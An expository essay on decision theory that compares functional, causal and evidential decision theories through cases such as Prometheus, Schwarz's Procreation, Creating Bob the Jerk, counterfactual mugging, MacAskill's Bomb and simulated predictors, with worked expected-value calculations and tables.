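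That answer uses the fact that you know you exist, but it can be restated without it. If G largely determines the decision, you will reason as your ancestors did and reach the same conclusion. If reading an essay can lead you to a different conclusion, then G only weakly influences the decision, and the link the argument depends on is weak. Another commenter similarly argued that someone who follows a formal decision theory against her instincts has removed most of her genes' influence on the decision, unless her genes also disposed her to adopt the theory.

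Even if there is a strong genetic link, genes may influence sex drive without affecting a decision as specific as whether to use contraception, since for most of human history a strong sex drive was enough to produce children. A commenter proposed indulging the desire and using birth control. The same loophole exists for any creator who selects on a proxy. An agent that has the proxy is more likely to exist, and it can withhold whatever the creator would have wanted from it but did not check.

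### What existence is worth

A commenter called ArisKatsaris changed the options in the Prometheus case to horrible self-mutilation or a million dollars. Prometheus created only the people he expected to choose mutilation. Suppose your chance of being created is 0.99 if you would choose mutilation and 0.01 if you would choose the money. Let E be the value you place on existing and M the harm of the mutilation, both in dollars. Choosing mutilation is the better plan if 0.99(E − M) is greater than 0.01(E + 1,000,000). Someone who values her existence at $10 million should therefore plan to accept any mutilation that she considers less bad than losing about $9.89 million.

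ArisKatsaris would take the million. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, 10,000 people may mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money, but ArisKatsaris already knows which sort of person they are. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid uses a similar case against FDT, in which a creator tends to make people who will cut off their own legs to nobody's benefit. Omnizoid argues that FDT recommends cutting them off, and that a theory of rational choice cannot recommend this.

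Heighn, a LessWrong writer who defends FDT, accepts the recommendation provided that the creator's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, a condition omnizoid's description had not specified. In that case, Heighn argues in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #3*, the procedure makes the decision both when the agent acts and earlier, in the creator's head, while she is considering whether to create the agent. If the earlier decision is to keep the legs, she never creates the agent.

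A creator can get only so much in this way, because if the mutilated life would be worse than no life, E − M is below zero and accepting mutilation is never the better policy. By this calculation, almost any smaller sacrifice is worth accepting if the forecasts are accurate enough. Someone who finds this absurd can deny that the chance of creation matters once she exists, but she can also doubt that never existing should be ranked against existing at all.

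HonoreDB anticipated that doubt, granting that some people would hate to cease existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. The post's suggestion is that most of us rate the universe higher for having us in it. But it is hard to see how existing could be better *for a person* than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for her, but then there would have been no one for it to be worse for. ArisKatsaris concluded that rewards and punishments only work on people who exist, so a bargain with a non-existent person is a sucker's bet.

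One can reply that the comparison needs only one world in which the person exists, and she exists in this one. She can judge her life good and rank it above its absence without supposing that anybody would have suffered from the absence. The argument about Prometheus may need even less, since it requires only that the world with her in it rank higher by her values. People often have preferences about worlds without them, such as preferences about what happens after their deaths.

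But if the premise rests on an agent's values, the answer will vary with those values. One commenter said that total utilitarians, who want the sum of everyone's welfare to be as large as possible, should take one box, while average utilitarians should take both, because an extra person with an ordinary life adds to the sum without changing the average. Another thought that an impartial agent wouldn't care about its own absence, because someone else would presumably be alive and happy instead. That holds if Prometheus has a fixed number of places to fill, but not if he creates every person whose blueprint pleases him, because then nobody replaces the people he rejects.

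Many philosophers accept an "Asymmetry", on which the misery a person would suffer is a reason against creating her but the happiness she would enjoy is no reason in favour. Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, restates his earlier finding that many survey participants count the promise of a good life as a reason to create a child. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. Even if the finding is sound, it concerns the reasons of would-be parents. A parent could have a reason to create a happy child without the child having any reason to make a choice that leaves her worse off in return for being created.

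ArisKatsaris also applied the argument to parents. Suppose your mother had you because she was 99.9% certain that you would support the Boston Celtics, or your parents had you because they were equally certain that you would become a jihadist. ArisKatsaris asked whether you must do as they expected because you value your existence. HonoreDB admitted that parents would have been a better example than evolution, since some parents surely do have justified expectations of this kind. HonoreDB added that the argument also suggested a way to build an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions.

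As another commenter pointed out, most parents predict their children's choices badly, so in ordinary families the chance of being born hardly varies with what the child would do. A further suggestion was that children should defy cruel parents as a group, to deter other parents from acting the same way. Being known to refuse blackmail helps a person when it makes blackmailers leave her alone, but a possible child who values existing loses if her parents are deterred from having her.

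### Schwarz's Procreation case

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues against FDT with a case that replaces Prometheus with a father. You are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, though you would much rather live miserably than never have lived. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a significant chance that you wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. An agent who follows CDT stays childless and has a much better life.

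The probabilities determine how good a miserable life must be for FDT to recommend having children. Suppose there is a 60% chance that your father decided by FDT, and that if he didn't, he had a 50% chance of having a child. Your chance of existing is then 0.8 if FDT recommends having children and 0.2 if it doesn't. FDT therefore recommends having children as long as a happy, childless life is worth less than four times as much as a miserable life with children.

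Prometheus responds to what you would choose, but your father in Procreation responded to what FDT recommends, whether or not you follow FDT yourself. A child who follows CDT is therefore just as likely to exist as one who follows FDT, and can then enjoy the childless life. Schwarz objects that an FDT agent evaluates an act by supposing that FDT in general recommends it, and so counts more than the consequences of her own dispositions. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average in cases like blackmail, but sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better in Procreation.

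Defenders of FDT call the comparison unfair. In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn argues that the case penalises agents for following FDT, whatever they decide, and that one could as easily write a case that penalises CDT. In Heighn's version, the father followed CDT, and agents who follow FDT supposedly live happily while those who follow CDT never exist. But this case doesn't mirror the original, because a father who follows CDT would stay childless whichever theory his children would have followed.

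Heighn's other variant, Procreation*, is better. Here the father followed whatever theory you follow. If a happy life is worth 300 and a miserable one 100, with the same probabilities as before, the expected values are as follows.

| | You follow FDT and have children | You follow CDT and stay childless |
|---|---|---|
| Procreation (father's theory is FDT either way) | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.8 × 300 = 240 |
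| Procreation* (father's theory is the same as yours) | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.2 × 300 = 60 |

FDT agents do worse than CDT agents in Schwarz's case and better in Heighn's, though they make the same choice in both and get the same value from it. Only the CDT agent's result changes, because in Procreation she benefits from a father who was willing to make a sacrifice that she won't make. This answers the charge that FDT agents do worse, at least when the comparison counts each theory's effects on who exists. Omnizoid's objection remains, which is that having the children is irrational in either version because you already exist and could stay childless.

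Other defenders doubt that the case is coherent. One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that your father can't have faced the same choice as you. Your reason for having children is that your existence is at stake, but your father's existence didn't depend on whether he had you. It might have depended on what his own father did, and so on back through the generations. Another commenter argued that the first ancestor in this chain had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and none of his descendants would exist.

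Schwarz replied that he had said only that you have *reason to believe* your father faced the same choice, and that he never meant the dependence to be certain. This seems enough to answer the objection. A family line could begin with somebody who had a child by mistake, or who wrongly believed that his own father had faced the choice. The second kind of founder would have the same information as everyone after him, so the same procedure would give the same answer.

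A commenter on Heighn's post questioned whether your father's decision and yours are linked so closely, since he presumably didn't simulate you and may simply have made an error. The same commenter asked whether FDT was condemning all your descendants to miserable lives. In the case as described, each of them would prefer a miserable life to none, but it doesn't follow that you should want to create them. If you care about their misery directly, it counts against having children, which could then stop being the better plan.

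### Creating Bob the Jerk

In another puzzle from LessWrong, Creating Bob the Jerk, the agent who might have created you doesn't exist either. Omega has given you a machine that can create Bob, a jerk who would make every day of your life worse. But if Bob had existed and you had not, he would have used such a machine to create you if and only if he expected you to do the same for him. Should you create him?

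A commenter calculated that creating Bob is worthwhile only if his company reduces your daily utility by less than half. Let Y be your daily utility without Bob and X the amount by which his company reduces it. Assume that for every world in which you exist and could create Bob, there is one in which he exists and could create you. If you would refuse, you get Y in the first world and nothing in the second, an average of Y/2. If you would create him, you get Y − X in both, which is better only if X is less than Y/2. The rule holds however long you live and whether or not you discount later days, provided that you treat both worlds the same way.

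The figure of a half comes entirely from assuming that the two sorts of world are equally common. If you exist first in a fraction w of them, refusing is worth wY, and creating Bob is worthwhile only if X is less than (1 − w)Y. Another commenter imagined existing in a thousand universes while Bob exists in one, in which case creating Bob is worthwhile only if you would lose less than about a thousandth of your utility.

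That commenter thought Bob's share would be smaller still, because a full description of Bob has to include a description of you. Bob is defined as someone who would recognise what you would do and create you in particular. If more complicated things are less likely to exist, Bob is much less likely to exist than you are. With a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of description, you could lose at most Y/1025 if Bob takes ten more bits to describe than you do.

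The person who proposed the rule was not convinced. You also have to describe Bob in some detail before you can consider the bargain, so a full description of you as you make this decision contains one of him, and the two may be about equally complex. If you describe him only loosely, many possible agents fit the description, and it isn't clear whether you owe them all the same favour. The same person also imagined an Anti-Bob, who would create you if you did *not* create Bob, and would create you and torture you for eternity if you did. Anyone who takes Bob seriously seems bound to take Anti-Bob seriously too, and Anti-Bob's offer is a reason not to create Bob.

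Some readers thought the offer made no sense. Bob is by definition someone you create, so he can't exist in a world without you and can't have offered you anything. The usual answer was that an updateless agent considers all possible worlds, and that some of them should contain a person like Bob who came into existence another way.

Another commenter removed the uncertainty about the odds by bringing back Prometheus, who designs you and Bob and tosses a fair coin to decide which of you to create. You win the toss, and he then lets you create Bob as well. You and Bob had the same chance, so the rule of a half applies. If Bob is merely annoying and finds you just as annoying, each of you would rather be the only one alive, but before the toss each of you does better if both would create the other. The commenter called this a sort of counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

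Another version of the case leaves out Bob. Prometheus tells you that he tossed a coin and created you because it landed heads. Had it landed tails, he would have created you if and only if he expected you to give him $100 after heads. He now asks for the $100. If E is the value you place on existing, then before the toss a policy of paying is worth half of E − $100 plus half of E, or E − $50, and a policy of refusing is worth E/2. Paying is therefore the better policy if E is more than $100. But the coin has already landed heads, and you will still exist if you keep the money.

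## Whether an agent that knows it was selected should still count its chance of selection

Prometheus's request for $100 after heads closely resembles counterfactual mugging, a problem much discussed on LessWrong in which the prize is money instead of existence. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If you win, he gives you $10,000 only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 had you lost. You lose, and he asks for the $100. You will never deal with him again. If he never errs, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is the better policy as long as he is right more than 50.5% of the time. But you have already lost the toss, so you will be $100 richer if you refuse.

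In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the prediction was favorable, so the agent sees the million and has to decide whether to leave the $1,000 beside it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a third case, MacAskill's Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you, put the bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and left it out if she expected you to take Left. She is wrong once in 10^24 cases. She left a note telling you that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

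The value of a policy of taking Left depends on what the simulated you saw. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why such details matter. An agent who would take both transparent boxes if she saw the million, but only one if it were missing, would falsify any forecast of what she will do. Their predictor therefore forecasts what she would do on seeing a full box. Suppose the predictor in Bomb likewise simulated your response to the bomb and the note. If you would take Right, you almost always lose $100. If you would take Left, you almost always find it empty and lose nothing, but once in 10^24 cases you die. Taking Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10^26. If you value it at $10 million, the expected loss from the risk of death is a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar.

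| Case and act | What the agent knows | Cost of the act to the person choosing | Gain from the policy ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes: leave the $1,000 | The second box is full | $1,000 | $979,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | She lost the toss | $100 | $4,950 |
| Bomb: take Left | The bomb is in Left | Her life, less the $100 saved | Almost $100 |

In two of these cases, the policy affects how likely the agent is to see what she sees. People who would take both boxes rarely see a full one, and people who would take Left rarely see a bomb. In counterfactual mugging, the coin alone determines who loses, so p is one half under either policy. The policy instead changes r(a), the value of the other outcome. Someone might leave the $1,000 because a person who would take it would probably not be looking at a full box. That reasoning doesn't support paying the mugger, because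 a person who would refuse was just as likely to lose the toss.

### The case for still counting it

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. The simplest is that people who would leave it get more money. Another is that CDT and EDT agents with enough notice would both bind themselves in advance to leave it, so it is also rational to act predictably as though one had done so. Binding takes foresight and sometimes money, and an agent may get no warning. But as MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent already in front of the boxes can still work out what she would have wanted to commit to, and do it. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will usually have foreseen her choice.

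The remaining argument is that an EDT agent will pay to avoid true and relevant information, which Yudkowsky and Soares think shows that something has gone wrong. If she cannot see into the boxes, she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see into them, she takes both and expects $11,000. So if the predictor foresees whether she will be wearing a blindfold, she should pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. An agent who chooses by the ex ante value of her policy would not pay for it.

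Yudkowsky and Soares add that the correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent who could rewrite her decision procedure would stop using CDT when dealing with future predictors. As far as they know, an FDT agent would never want to rewrite hers in a problem that treats agents fairly. Some causal theorists accept the result and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Stability seems desirable in a decision procedure, but bad procedures can also be stable. For example, someone who always follows her horoscope may read in it that she should keep consulting horoscopes.

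The argument is more familiar when put as an everyday bet. A good predictor stakes $200 against your $100 on a fair coin. Neither of you can force the other to pay, and he will pay only if he predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. The bet is worth $50 to you beforehand if you would pay after losing, and nothing if you wouldn't. Most people think that one should pay after losing a bet, but they may think so because they value honesty, in which case their judgement isn't evidence about what an agent who cares only about money should do.

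Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison between the transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker. The stakes are the same in both, yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the thought of dying in the desert, or of betraying a rescuer, sways people's judgement. An intuition that changes with the wording is weak evidence, but that applies equally to the intuition that one should pay the driver and the intuition that one should take both boxes.

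### The case for ignoring it

MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain about the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. An agent breaks this principle by leaving the $1,000, paying the mugger or taking the bomb. MacAskill expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and he answers that a principle for near-certainty would work just as well. That seems right about Bomb. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the bomb is fake still faces a 99% chance of death if she takes Left to save $100.

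Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. You are sure you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you do can change that. He admits neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

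Causal theorists usually support such verdicts with dominance reasoning, which rules out an act if some other act is never worse and sometimes better, whatever the state of the world. Levinstein and Soares (2020) reject this reasoning in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and present a case in which they think a dominated act is best. They disagree with causal theorists about what "whatever the state of the world" means, because a causal theorist holds the prediction fixed when she compares acts, while an FDT agent lets it vary with her choice.

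*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 reply to MacAskill, accepts that FDT recommends taking Left and argues that this is correct because people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. The post quotes a commenter who compared MacAskill's verdict to calling the victims of a plane crash stupid for having boarded. The comparison fits someone choosing a policy before the prediction, because a passenger boards without knowing that the plane will crash. The person in Bomb has already read the note, so she knows that the bomb is in Left when she chooses.

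A commenter defending the post said that the description of Bomb doesn't guarantee that the scene ever takes place. A predictor can work out what you would do on seeing a bomb even if you never see one, and if you would take Left, you almost certainly never will see one. Another commenter found this incoherent, since whatever is happening to you is real. Schwarz had earlier replied to a similar defence that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. An agent who was unsure whether she was the person or the predictor's simulation would have an ordinary reason to take Left. But an agent who has the note and no such doubt is in the one case in 10^24 where her policy of taking Left kills her.

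The argument has continued recently with little progress. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, argues that one-boxing must be right if the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, from June 2026, argues that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that the recommendations attributed to it are implausible. The lack of detail matters less in Bomb than in other cases, because Bomb's predictor runs a simulation, which makes the shared function about as clear as it could be. The two sides still disagree about whether someone who can see the bomb should care about that function.

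### Binding oneself and choosing later

The argument from binding starts from the claim that it is rational to bind yourself to an act and concludes that it is rational to choose the act without being bound. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. If you know about Newcomb's problem before the prediction and can bind yourself to taking one box, you should. But when you later take the box, you will be carrying out the earlier plan as an automaton would, not making a decision. He is sympathetic to the view of Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that an ideally rational agent needs the ability to bind itself. Such an agent could end up with one box without ever having rationally decided to take only one.

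A defender of FDT can answer that the predictor responds to what the agent will do, whether a mechanism or a resolution makes her do it. Before the prediction, then, a reliable resolution is worth as much as a binding mechanism. But once the boxes are full, an agent with only a resolution can still take the extra $1,000, which a bound agent cannot, so she needs a reason not to.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn goes further than Schwarz and recommends committing to one box without knowing whether one will ever face the problem. He also treats the decision as made before the prediction, because he thinks deliberating about the boxes only reveals a view the agent already held. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) objects that people do reconsider and reach quite different conclusions. His version of Newcomb's problem therefore gives participants plenty of time to think after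 the predictor has filled the boxes.

Neal also describes versions of the problem that someone could run today, in which the predictor uses statistical patterns and is accurate enough that EDT recommends taking one box. He argues that taking both is clearly rational in these versions. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that CDT itself would then recommend one box, because the participant could not tell whether she was the simulation. His examples keep one box opaque, so they don't cover an agent who has seen the outcome. They do weaken one argument for counting selection, which is that causal reasoning must do badly whenever predictions are good.

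Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of being predictable another way, by changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse on ordinary causal grounds, and blackmailers will leave her alone. The engineer could likewise build machines that enjoy sharing. This helps an engineer who has yet to build a machine, but it doesn't help a machine that already exists and cares only about money. Schwarz's well-designed agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise.

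A post from July 2026, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, keeps FDT's recommendations but places the reason to take Left outside decision theory, roughly in cooperation with one's past self. MacAskill could then keep his account of expected utility and still allow a person to take Left for this other reason. But people usually owe cooperation to someone who has made a plan or asked for something. The person in Bomb may never have thought about bombs and predictors before she read the note, so she would have to cooperate with an imaginary past self who was asked in advance.

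### Who does better depends on whom we count

Suppose that when the second box is full, 1,000 people would leave the $1,000 and another 1,000 would take both boxes. All of them would take both if the second box were empty. The predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Would leave the $1,000 | Would take both |
|---|---|---|
| Number who see a full box | 990 | 10 |
| Their average winnings | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
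| Number who see an empty box | 10 | 990 |
| Their average winnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over all 1,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |

People who take both boxes get more than those who leave the $1,000 when the box is visibly full, and the two groups get the same amount when it is visibly empty. Overall, though, those who would leave the $1,000 win about ninety times as much. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which one group does at least as well as another in every category but worse overall because a larger share of its members are in the poorer categories. Similarly, in Bomb, people who would take Left do better on average, but among those who find a bomb, only the ones who take Right survive.

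Schwarz thinks it is better to test a theory by how its followers do across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", than by this overall average. CDT usually wins on his test, though he admits he can't prove that the test is better. It amounts to comparing people within each row of the table, so it leaves out what FDT's defenders want to count.

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski, who works on related theories, proposes the opposite rule, that every decision problem should specify how agents predictably come to be in it. He calls this the problem's construction and scores a policy by its expected utility over everything the construction might produce. For Bomb, that includes all the cases in which the predictor puts no bomb in Left.

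MacAskill objected that this would have us ignore what we learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He claimed that avocado is still the best choice by your earlier beliefs. Demski answered that a policy can give a different act for each thing you might learn, and that the best policy, even by your earlier beliefs, is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. Using information this way gives the same result as updating on it, unless your response to one discovery affects what happens if you discover something else, as it does in Bomb and the transparent boxes.

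Under Demski's rule, the answer also depends heavily on whether a predictor really placed the bomb, which the agent may not know. If a prankster puts a bomb in front of everybody, along with a false note about a predictor, people see the same scene whatever they would do. Taking Right is then the better policy ex ante as well. MacAskill's agent has to be extremely confident in the story about the predictor for Left to be the better policy, since it saves her only $100. If she values her life at $10 million, a one in 100,000 chance that the bomb would be there regardless cancels the gain.

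A third measure is how much an agent's winnings change when only its theory changes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) applies this measure to the standard Newcomb's problem. If the agent's theory completely determines the forecast, an EDT agent wins $1,000,000 and a CDT agent wins $1,000. If the theory has no effect on the forecast, a CDT agent wins $1,000 more than an EDT agent. In intermediate cases, an EDT agent wins more on average if switching it to CDT would raise the chance of an empty box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A causal theorist can accept these results because adopting a theory can causally affect the forecast. She can therefore advise an engineer to build agents that take one box, while still thinking that each agent chooses badly when it does so.

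MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate whether an act is rational with which procedure it is good to have. CDT, as its defenders usually mean it, addresses the first question, whereas the claim that FDT agents get more out of life concerns the second. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would hope a beloved daughter follows. MacAskill answers that you should hope she one-boxes if you don't know what is in the boxes, but takes both if you have looked and she hasn't. The parent who has looked and the parent who hasn't disagree in the same way as the ex post and ex ante views, so the test can't decide between those views.

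Comparing the average payoffs of each theory's followers can also mislead. In a comment on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, imagines a group of agents who all reason as FDT recommends, except for one CDT mutant whom nobody can identify. They pair off at random for a prisoner's dilemma. With a hundred agents and the payoffs from the twin case, the mutant always meets a cooperator and gets $1,001,000, while the others average about $989,900. Although nobody punishes the others for following FDT, they can't get what the mutant gets, because all ninety-nine would receive only $1,000 each if their shared procedure recommended defecting. Wei Dai doesn't think the case refutes FDT, but he finds it odd that the mutant should take care not to become like everyone else.

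### Environments that punish a theory

Schwarz points out that someone could give FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents good ones. An engineer who expected this would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory does best in every problem, and they limit their claim to "fair" problems, such as Newcomb's, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand.

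Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon fills the opaque one if and only if she finds that you would take *two* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everybody should take both boxes in Revenge. People who would one-box in the original then get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. If the forecasts are perfect and you will face one of the two problems, a disposition to one-box in the original pays more on average only if the chance of facing the original is above 50.03%. Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other, so we can't say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world.

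A commenter replied that we face something like the original case every day, whenever people decide whether to trust us by judging our character, and that demons who reward untrustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that in everyday life people also care about integrity and each other, so they can have causal reasons to act in a trustworthy way. Both points seem right. Everyday trust is a good reason to be someone who keeps agreements, but it doesn't favour FDT over a causal theory combined with kinder preferences.

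By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, Revenge is unfair because the demon rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no real difference between the two problems, since both demons pay people for having a certain disposition. But in the original problem, an agent can make the right choice and so be someone the predictor rewards, whereas nothing she chooses in Revenge has any bearing on the money in the box. A causal theorist will reply that her choice has no bearing on the money in the original either. So the definition of fairness relies on a kind of dependence that the two sides already disagree about.

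The definition also has a technical gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote. Suppose I keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and others may win. A fair comparison would have each agent play against a copy of itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know a general method for converting problems in this way.

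### The procedures that result

A CDT agent who can rewrite herself will count selection only where she can still cause it. If she rewrites herself on Monday, she will make herself leave the $1,000 when a predictor is due to examine her on Tuesday, because this causes him to fill the second box, but she will still take both boxes if he examined her on Sunday. In counterfactual mugging, binding herself to pay is worth $4,950 before the forecast. After the forecast but before the toss, it costs her $50 on average and gains her nothing. MacAskill's preferred view, global CDT, has a similar result because it rates acts and dispositions separately by their effects. Taking both boxes can be the right act even though leaving the $1,000 is the right disposition to have acquired. An agent gets no benefit from adopting this view after she has been examined.

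Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), which removes this dependence on dates. Barnett agrees with CDT that causes are what matter but thinks CDT wrongly gives no weight to predictors and simulations. A PCDT agent chooses a policy and refuses to condition on certain observations. Barnett admits that this refusal is counterintuitive but argues that the theory can't take account of predictors without it. Barnett also considers the refusal a virtue in an agent that has to give reliable assurances. The engineer's machine is such an agent, because she builds it only if she can rely on it to share.

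MacDermott and colleagues show that, to take only one box, the agent has to both choose a rule and set aside what she has seen. They use a graph in which the agent's decision rule causes both the forecast and the act. CDT evaluates a change to the act alone, which leaves the forecast as it was. Updateless CDT, a close relative of PCDT, evaluates a change to the rule, and the forecast changes with it. If the agent changes the rule but treats the full box as a known fact, the forecast can no longer make a difference, and she takes both boxes, as she would under CDT.

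Their classification also separates updateless CDT from FDT, which differs in what it counts as a cause. If two machines run the same source code, physically altering one doesn't change the other, so an updateless CDT agent defects against her twin. An FDT agent considers what would happen if the code gave a different result everywhere, and cooperates. In principle, one could learn what updateless CDT needs to know by randomly assigning rules to agents and recording how predictors respond, but no known experiment would do the same for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only correlations between rules and outcomes, is probably an adequate substitute.

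The table gives their verdicts for the transparent boxes and the twin, and applies the same formulas to the other two cases.

| Procedure | Full second box | Lost toss | Visible bomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, bound only after the forecast or copying | Take both | Refuse | Right | Defect |
| CDT, bound before the forecast or copying | Leave the $1,000 | Pay | Left | Cooperate |
| FDT with updating | Take both | Refuse | Right | Cooperate |
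| Updateless CDT | Leave the $1,000 | Pay | Left | Defect |
| FDT, updateless EDT | Leave the $1,000 | Pay | Left | Cooperate |

Few people have defended the position in the third row, which suits anyone who thinks that copies matter but that selection stops mattering once it is over. Someone with this view would cooperate with her twin and refuse the mugger.

Fully updateless choice is the opposite extreme, since the agent never changes the weights she gives to possible worlds. A reader of cousin_it's post objected that the person who meets the mugger has learned which world she is in. The reply was that her decision still affects both worlds, because the predictor's forecast in the winning world depends on it. One commenter noted that we give the two worlds equal weight only because we see no reason to favour either. The theory therefore needs a source for its starting weights, and an agent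 who starts with bad ones can't correct them by observing the world.

It is also unclear how much of her knowledge the agent should ignore. Suppose she has far more computing power than the predictor. He reasons that she will calculate his forecast, treat it as settled and take both boxes, so he leaves the opaque box empty. She would do better not to calculate it, but cousin_it observed in 2010 that existing formal versions of the theory gave an agent no way to stop thinking. Wei Dai wrote in 2023 that the problem was still open. The obvious remedy is for the agent to ignore facts she has worked out as well as facts she has seen, but he added that nobody knew how to do this without causing other problems.

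## Counting simulated copies when a predictor runs them

The causal case for taking both boxes assumes that the predictor has already made its prediction. An agent can't be sure of this if the predictor works by simulating her. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem shows the simulation two boxes that look just like the real ones, and puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box if and only if the simulation takes one box. Someone looking at two boxes could be the real agent, whose opaque box is already full or empty, or the simulation, whose choice determines whether the predictor fills the real opaque box.

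This can give a CDT agent a reason to take one box. Let c be her credence, or degree of belief, that she is the simulation, and suppose that in either role she wants the real agent to have as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the real agent $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs $1,000. One-boxing is better when

c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

which means that c is above 1/1001. At a credence of 1%, one-boxing is already worth $9,010 more than two-boxing. At one half, as Cooper and colleagues calculate, it is worth $499,500 more.

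The agent one-boxes, as FDT recommends, but for a different reason. She thinks she controls either her own act or the forecast, but not both, and she isn't sure which. If she can tell that she is real, she loses this reason to one-box. Schwarz is certain that he is not a simulation, so he would still take both boxes.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even when nobody simulates her, because whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves. This is much harder to accept, since a predictor who predicts by looking up her nationality in a table has nothing in his head that she could mistake herself for.

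### If the simulation cares only about itself

The calculation depends on the simulation wanting the real agent to be rich. If each of them wants money only for herself, the simulation gains nothing when the predictor fills the real agent's box. One-boxing then gains an agent nothing if she is the simulation and loses her $1,000 if she is real, so a CDT agent takes both boxes however likely she thinks it is that she is the simulation.

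Selfishness doesn't change what an EDT agent chooses in this case. With a perfect predictor, she gets $1,000,000 if she is real and one-boxes, and $1,000 if she is real and two-boxes. Her probability of being real is 1 − c either way, so she takes one box.

A selfish CDT agent could fix the problem by changing what she wants before the predictor copies her. A commenter on *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post about selfish copies, gave the example of D, who wants to be king of the universe and is about to step into a copying machine. The commenter suggested that D should first replace the wish "I am king" with "D is king", so that the copy will work for D as well. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who does this the night before causes her simulation to care about the original agent's bank account. But the commenter also noted that if D might walk out of the machine as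 the copy, a wish that favours D may not serve D's selfish interests.

Cooper and colleagues avoid the issue by giving every copy the same utility function over final outcomes. The copies also share a utility function in every case below except the last.

### Thirding and halfing

When the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, an agent with no other clues should presumably assign a credence of one half to being the simulation. The right credence is less obvious if the predictor only sometimes runs one. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if and only if the simulation takes one box. On heads, he runs no simulation and fills the box at random. The box is therefore full with probability 3/4 for an agent who one-boxes and 1/4 for an agent who two-boxes.

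She could be real after heads, real after tails, or the simulation after tails. This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erase her memory between wakings, and ask her each time how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Under halfing, the agent's credence in heads is 1/2. She was going to face two boxes at least once however the coin landed, so facing them gives her no evidence about the coin. She splits the other 1/2 evenly between being the real agent after tails and being the simulation, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4. Under thirding, she weights each outcome of the coin by how many copies it produces. Over many tosses, a third of the agents facing boxes are real after heads, a third are real after tails, and a third are simulations, so her credence in being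 a simulation is 1/3.

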